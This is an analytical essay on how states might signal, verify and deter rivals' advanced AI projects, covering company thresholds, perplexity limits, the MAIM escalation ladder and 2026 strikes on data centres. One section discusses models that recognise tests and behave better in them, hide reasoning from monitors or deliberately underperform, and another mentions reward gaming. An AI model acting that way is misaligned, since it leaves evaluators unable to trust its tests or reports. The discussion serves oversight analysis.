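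On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The statements can both be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's direction. Anthropic made the announcement in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice on the company's website. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

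The date of the crossing is still uncertain by about four months, even though the threshold had a written definition, the company cooperated and an outside evaluator had unusual access. This supports Abecassis's point about smooth progress. It also gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja, because an acceleration that takes this long leaves time for a response. METR found that people still directed the research and AI mostly assisted them, so Anthropic had not begun the kind of recursion that MAIM is meant to prevent.

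### A promise about oneself and a threat to a rival

Company policies resemble a limited signalling response in that someone announces in advance what will happen at a threshold, but the company that crosses the threshold is also the one that responds. At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems inside the company, strengthen its security and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. When it declared the threshold met, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

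A threshold based on expectation suits a promise of this kind. If Anthropic expects a doubling that never comes, it has strengthened its security earlier than it needed to. But a state that applied the same rule to a rival would be sabotaging it because of a forecast. The rival could not prevent this by staying below the line, because the rule depends on the other government's expectations.

A company has the data on its own models, but it also has commercial reasons to conclude that it has not crossed its own threshold, and it can rewrite the policy if the threshold becomes inconvenient. A government that fears a rival lacks comparable data about that rival and has reasons to conclude that the rival has crossed the threshold.

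A company's promise could still help as an assurance, which complements a threat, because a rival that believes a lab is holding back has less reason to attack it. At the end of November, Anthropic said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company knew the original date or will see the training start, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the disclosure a costly signal of sorts, but it is likely to reassure American investors more than Chinese military leaders.

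### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal starts from how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. One that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4 and is the better predictor.

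In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it falls when a lab finds a more efficient way to train a model, and much recent progress seems to have come from efficiency.

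Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he listed drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

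| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. A lab near the limit could shift its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its makers want. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. A developer could presumably exploit both.

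Even a limit that nobody gamed would slow AI progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models anyone can download improved 52 per cent as fast at a given perplexity as the best open models did overall. If the same held at the leading labs, which Ivanov is unsure of, a year's worth of progress would take just under two years under the limit.

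Foreign governments face the more basic problem that pretraining loss is measured inside a lab, at a stage the public never sees. OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell this about competitors in its own country, a government across the Pacific is unlikely to do better.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's behaviour also reveal little about what it does at other times if it recognises the tests and behaves better in them. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers run 1,000 cases and the model suspects a test in all but 40. A dangerous behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of cases where the model suspects nothing has about a two in three chance of never appearing in those 40 (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the model suspected nothing in all 1,000 cases, the testers would expect to see the behaviour ten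 times. Testers cannot work out how often a model suspects a test just by counting the cases in which it mentions one, because it may consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it, or suspect more than it reveals.

In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour (behaviour their makers do not intend), with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to IT之家, Kaplan cautioned that greater awareness of testing complicates this trend. The lower scores may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests.

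This directly affects OpenAI's proposal, which would have labs show that they can monitor their models before they pass the first limit. Kaplan acknowledged that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked. Tests of dangerous abilities could also be unreliable if a model deliberately did badly. Kaplan's caution was about alignment tests and is not evidence that this has happened, but an inspector from a rival state would have to rule it out.

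### What verification could add

Inspections would help mainly by reducing false alarms. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 20 to 2 per cent, the probability that an alarm was real would rise from 31 to 82 per cent. Having let the inspectors in, the rival would also know that the other side had seen a crossing.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking the location of chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI, which would suit a limit on computing power. Inspectors would need access more like METR's to judge how far AI has taken over research or how fast a lab is progressing. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some.

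METR's investigation shows roughly what such access can achieve. It improved on Anthropic's public account and produced a clear conclusion with honest error margins. But METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept the judgement of a Californian nonprofit. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also be far stronger if the reader were a rival, because data that show how fast a lab is progressing may also show how to progress faster. Anthropic also cooperated willingly. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

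Without inspectors, states would have to rely on spying, which works only while labs are easy to spy on. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a balance based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's projects. Security would have to keep AI models away from terrorists while still letting foreign governments observe the projects. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying its next training run was to protect its models better against theft. That protection will probably make the company safer, but it will also make it harder for a foreign government to tell whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold.

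## Limited responses to a rival's AI project

Under MAIM, a government that was sure a rival had crossed an AI capability threshold would sabotage the rival's project, with increasing severity if the rival carried on. Most of these steps work by damaging the project rather than by warning the rival, and some work only if the rival doesn't notice them. To persuade a rival to stop, a state needs an act that the rival can see, understand and respond to in time.

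### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding or disarming their nuclear forces. If it loses control, the AI itself may threaten everyone. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before either happens.

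They think AI powers are already in this situation. A state can expect an attack on its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable, and it can do little to prevent one. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. As a precedent, they recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

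Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder with five levels:

1. espionage against AI developers;
2. covert sabotage, including the theft of models and hidden interference with their training;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

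Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the standoff stable. They say governments should explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, improve their cyber options so that they don't have to use missiles, and stop smugglers from supplying advanced chips to reckless governments. They might also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to preserve their mutual vulnerability. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states a reason to negotiate something better.

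### Which steps would send a message

A state that spies on a rival's AI project sends no signal unless the rival catches the spies. Covert sabotage has the same drawback, although Hendrycks and colleagues see its secrecy as an advantage. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary failure and cause little diplomatic trouble.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a foreign state is interfering with its latest training run. A sabotaged run disappoints 80 per cent of the time, and an untouched one 20 per cent. If the run disappoints, the probability of sabotage is

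(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

The lab's managers will probably look for a bug and start again. The saboteur gains some time, which may be useful, but the rival learns nothing about where the threshold lies or what would happen if it continued the project.

Publicity creates the opposite problem, because a rival could retaliate for an ordinary software fault. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. If that raised the lab's initial estimate of the probability of sabotage to 50 per cent, the same disappointing run would raise it to 80 per cent.

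Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is reasonable for a general risk of sabotage. But sabotage meant as a warning also carries a demand, and a rival that doesn't know who sabotaged its project can't tell whose terms to accept or who could promise to leave it alone.

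Open attacks are much easier to notice than covert ones. They also do damage, so the rival has to work out whether the attack was the whole response or the first part of a larger one. A government that wanted to warn its rival would have to keep the attack small, admit to it at once and explain what would prevent another. The MAIM ladder has no separate step for such an attack.

### Four possible warnings

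Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use escalating interventions to show growing concern and a willingness to go further. Several of the milder options involve no sabotage.

| Warning | Would the rival see it? | Can the sender reverse it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published intelligence | Yes, and so would everyone else | No | The rival finds the source and closes it |
| Demand for an inspection | Yes | Yes, with some loss of credibility | The rival refuses, and the sender must act or back down |
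| Export restrictions | Yes, but it may take them for trade policy | Yes, by a new order | The rival retaliates or develops its own supplies |
| Small acknowledged disruption | Yes | Only in part, if it destroys data or equipment | The rival retaliates, perhaps with force |

A state can publish intelligence to show a rival that it has seen the rival cross a threshold, as Kennedy did when he revealed the missiles in Cuba. It may lose a valuable source by doing so, which makes publication a costly signal of sorts. But the rival learns more about what the state knows than about what it would do, because a government with no intention of acting could publish the same evidence in the hope that others would act.

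A demand for an inspection gives the rival something definite to do, but if the rival agreed, the inspectors would need a way to settle the question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with an American-Soviet treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept, so a rival could let the inspectors in and still dispute what they found.

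Export restrictions are some evidence of resolve because the sender's own companies lose sales. They can also hinder a rival as well as warn it. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a powerful state could cut a rival off from the best AI hardware for months, perhaps years, because the hardware's supply chains are easily disrupted. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Beijing might see one more restriction as a continuation of that policy rather than a response to something a Chinese lab had just done.

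The closest equivalent to a nuclear warning shot is a small acknowledged disruption, such as a brief interruption of work at one data centre. It would kill nobody if it went to plan, but it would be by far the most dangerous of the four responses. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A brief interruption should fall well short of that threshold, but the Americans might not know at first whether the attack was over.

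A government could copy the French rule of launching one limited strike as a warning and then attacking with full force. But while an opponent can't escape France's strategic weapons by moving its army, an AI lab could move or copy its work after the warning, before the second attack.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a limited and reversible restriction on an American company, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable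 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major American use of export law to restrict AI models instead of chips.

On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

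The government's measure involving Anthropic had several features that a warning to a rival should have. Everyone could see it, the government could withdraw it with a letter, and Anthropic learned which commitments it had to keep, though only after more than two weeks of talks.

The order also shows that a restriction can affect more people than its wording suggests, since it applied to foreigners but Americans lost the models too. Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the company reviewed a demonstration of an alleged "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and found only minor weaknesses of a kind that other models share. The order may also have had another explanation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over the use of its AI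 in war.

Anthropic is an American company subject to American law, so it obeyed an order that it thought was poorly founded. A Chinese lab would have no such obligation. The case is decent evidence that a government can design a restriction it can later lift, but it gives no reason to think a rival government would give way to one. The order also didn't remove a capability, since Anthropic still had both models and could start restoring access within a day of getting permission.

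### Data centres as targets in war

In 2026 states also attacked data centres with drones and missiles. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026), and Kahn (2026) describes outages in banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites were supporting enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026). Iran was therefore responding to the sites' perceived role in the war rather than to anyone's progress in AI.

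The damage lasted much longer than the attack. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026) reports that in September Amazon still could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere. A state that meant to interrupt a rival's project for a day could likewise destroy something the rival could not replace, and the rival would then have less reason to believe the state had intended a warning.

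Russia began systematic strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September. RTVI's *Скорбная Data* (2026) reports the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that some of them provided communications and computing power to the Ukrainian army. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex (Russia's main internet company), one that the bank Sberbank was still building, and one belonging to the social network VK.

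President Zelensky acknowledged the first Yandex strike and explained, in remarks quoted in UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* (2026), that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres and was still doing so. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that a senior official familiar with the operation told Politico the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. The message was very clear because Ukraine answered in kind, admitted it and said why. But Ukraine hit five sites in ten days and also wanted to disrupt Russian military planning, so the strikes were more than a signal. It is unclear whether they made Russia hold back.

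The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who said that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Moscow crossed it. RTVI notes that Russia had destroyed a Ukrainian government data centre in February 2022 and damaged another important site in July 2026, so any such line was not strictly observed.

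The wars also give some evidence of how much such attacks achieve. Scientific American reports that when a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost, only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in three other countries. AI projects may be easier to hurt, because a company can rent spare servers for a website much more easily than it can keep a second copy of its largest AI cluster. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with advanced American chips that Russia struggles to buy under sanctions. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set Russian AI back significantly, though Mint describes the long-term effect as uncertain.

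Within days a Russian regional governor proposed putting data centres in old quarries and open-pit mines. A peacetime rival would probably also respond to a small disruption by trying to put its data centres in better-protected places, and it would have more time to do so. This is a serious problem for a state that relies on MAIM, since its later threats depend on the rival's data centres staying visible and vulnerable.

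All these attacks took place during existing wars. Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other for years, so hitting a data centre added little to the danger between them. A similar attack by one nuclear power on another in peacetime could start a war.

### A larger prize

In the earlier example of a warning shot, the opponent gained 10 if the defender yielded and lost 40 if the defender escalated. He stopped once he put the chance of escalation above 0.2, and the warning raised his estimate from 0.15 to 0.41. Now let the prize be 100, because the rival expects superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage over everyone else. If *q* is its estimate of the chance of escalation, carrying on is worth

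100 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* = 100 − 140*q*.

This stays above zero until *q* reaches about 0.71. After the same warning, *q* is 0.41 and carrying on is still worth about 42, so the rival ignores the warning.

The sender could look for a more convincing act. In the original example, resolved defenders gave the warning four times as often as irresolute ones. To raise the rival's estimate of the sender's resolve to 0.71, resolved senders would have to perform the act about 14 times as often as irresolute ones. The two types are unlikely to differ that much in how often they publish intelligence or impose a new export restriction. The sender could also threaten a larger loss, but at an estimate of 0.41 that loss would have to be about 142 instead of 40, much worse than losing a few data centres.

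Sabotage may be an especially weak threat here. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that halts its AI project loses much the same as one whose project an enemy has disabled. Suppose that, compared with stopping, completing the project would leave the rival 100 better off and sabotage would leave it only 5 worse off. If the probability of sabotage is *q*, carrying on is worth 100 − 105*q*, so the rival stops only if it thinks sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely.

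Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that can't be deterred. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods if states reserved their threats for the most dangerous ones. If it continued despite several milder interventions, other states would also learn how determined it was. This is a fair argument for using the threat to slow the race and learn about the rival, which is a different aim from persuading the rival to stop. A state that announced it was trying to persuade the rival to stop, but expected only to slow it and learn more, could damage its own credibility.

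Wildeford and Delaney question the assumed prize of 100. When they wrote, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, so the first country to build superintelligence might not stay ahead for long. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their article that a gap of a few months could become a large difference in ability once AI sped up research. He accepted that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap stayed small. A small gap therefore makes a warning more likely to work, but it also means the sender has less need to give one.

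### No way back and little time

A state can't give up an AI capability the way the Soviet Union could ship its missiles home from Cuba or an invading army can withdraw. It can delete a model, but it would struggle to prove that no copy remained, and its researchers would still know how they had built it. A state that has crossed the threshold can therefore still meet Schelling's demand to "Stop where you are", but not his demand to "go back".

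A state that wants to prevent a rival from gaining an AI capability must warn it beforehand, when the evidence is weaker and false alarms are more likely. Once the rival has the capability, the state can only ask for something else, such as inspections or limits on how the rival uses the model. Some thresholds are better suited to a response after they are crossed, because the rival can at least partly reverse what it did. For example, a lab that has let AI systems take over its research can put people back in charge, even if it keeps what it has learned so far.

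States may also have little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if autonomous AI made research only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. If a state then needed two months to confirm what its rival was doing and two weeks to agree on a warning, and the rival needed a month to decide, those three and a half months would allow almost three years of progress at the old pace. Even the 19 days between the June order and the return of Anthropic's models would allow about six months of progress at that pace.

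If autonomous research needs months or years to reach superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, there is time for a state to warn its rival and for the rival to respond. Abecassis fears that it could take days or weeks. If it does, a state that stopped to warn its rival would probably lose its chance to disable the project, so leaders would be tempted to attack without warning. A rival that understood this would have good reason to treat even a mild warning as the start of an attack.

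### Whether a threat of sabotage would be believed

Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and usually easy to attribute, and retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage. AI progress is gradual, and advanced AI could make attacks hard to attribute by imitating another country's methods. Sabotage might also fail, because the rival could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

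Wildeford and Delaney consider the threat's credibility the biggest problem, because the victim of an attack can threaten to retaliate. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this and dismiss the threat as a bluff. Governments also still see training AI models as normal and missile strikes on data centres as far from normal. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for the United States, which would be to protect its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They concede that this would be risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear thresholds.

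Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state acts against a rival's AI project before any attack, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, instead of retaliating afterwards. It therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive an attack or proof of who launched one. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard a bid for total dominance as the act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect norms to change once governments understand the danger.

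The distinction answers some of the objections, but it makes effectiveness more important, because a pre-emptive attack is of little use unless it works. A government that has to justify an attack now also can't rely on norms that have not yet changed. If other countries see its warning as unprovoked aggression, the rival will find it easier to refuse.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

The danger of losing control of AI might not by itself persuade states to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why, using a model first circulated in December 2025. In the model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner gets nearly everything if the AGI is safe, but if it isn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it.

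Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the probability that the AI is safe, *D* the damage from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. If second place is worth nothing, the payoffs are

leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state therefore deploys as soon as *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

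If *π* = 0.5, *D* = 100 and *I* = 10, leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 20, but a state can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". With a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so both states race to lead. If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020 but the lower one stays at 20, so the greater danger doesn't discourage racing. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits normally survives, so greater danger makes it more cautious.

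Tan concludes that "warning shots", by which he means AI accidents that frighten everyone, will not stop the race. A threat of sabotage is different because the loss would fall only on the state that carries on, so it doesn't cancel out. With the figures above, an expected loss of 50 from sabotage would raise the lower limit from 20 to 120 and close the suicide region. Tan finds a similar effect for a fine or forfeited deposit that only the deploying side would pay. The model is therefore a good argument against relying on shared fear, and it gives some support to threats, provided the rival believes them.

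Tan recommends sharing the prize, because a state that expects a decent share has less reason to rush. The example with a prize of 100 also shows the value of such assurance. After the original warning, carrying on was worth about 42 to the rival. If the rival could count on slightly more than 42 by stopping, say through guaranteed access to the benefits of AI, the warning would work without a stronger threat. If it instead expected to lose 40 by stopping, because the state that warned it would then win the race, it would carry on however likely escalation was.

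In Tan's analysis, when both states are far from success, inspections let each see that there is no need to hurry. But if inspectors report that one is about to win, the other may deploy an unsafe system at once. A state that demands inspections should therefore settle beforehand what the state that is behind will get.

Tan's results depend on second place in the race being worth almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would allow complete domination. They also think a state can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. If they are right, the rival has more to gain from stopping than Tan assumes.

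### The danger of doing nothing

Racing without any such regime could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states would have a reason to attack a rival before it obtained AGI, especially if the rival could not convincingly promise not to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They say critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself.

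A warning that carries some risk of war may still be safer than silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war. A small acknowledged disruption removes this danger if it works but raises it to 15 per cent if it fails, so it is worth trying only if its chance of working is more than one in three. A demand for inspection that raises the danger only to 11 per cent if it fails is worth trying if its chance of working is more than about 9 per cent. If the prize for winning the race is very large, both responses may be unlikely to work, but the demand for inspection is worth trying at much lower odds.
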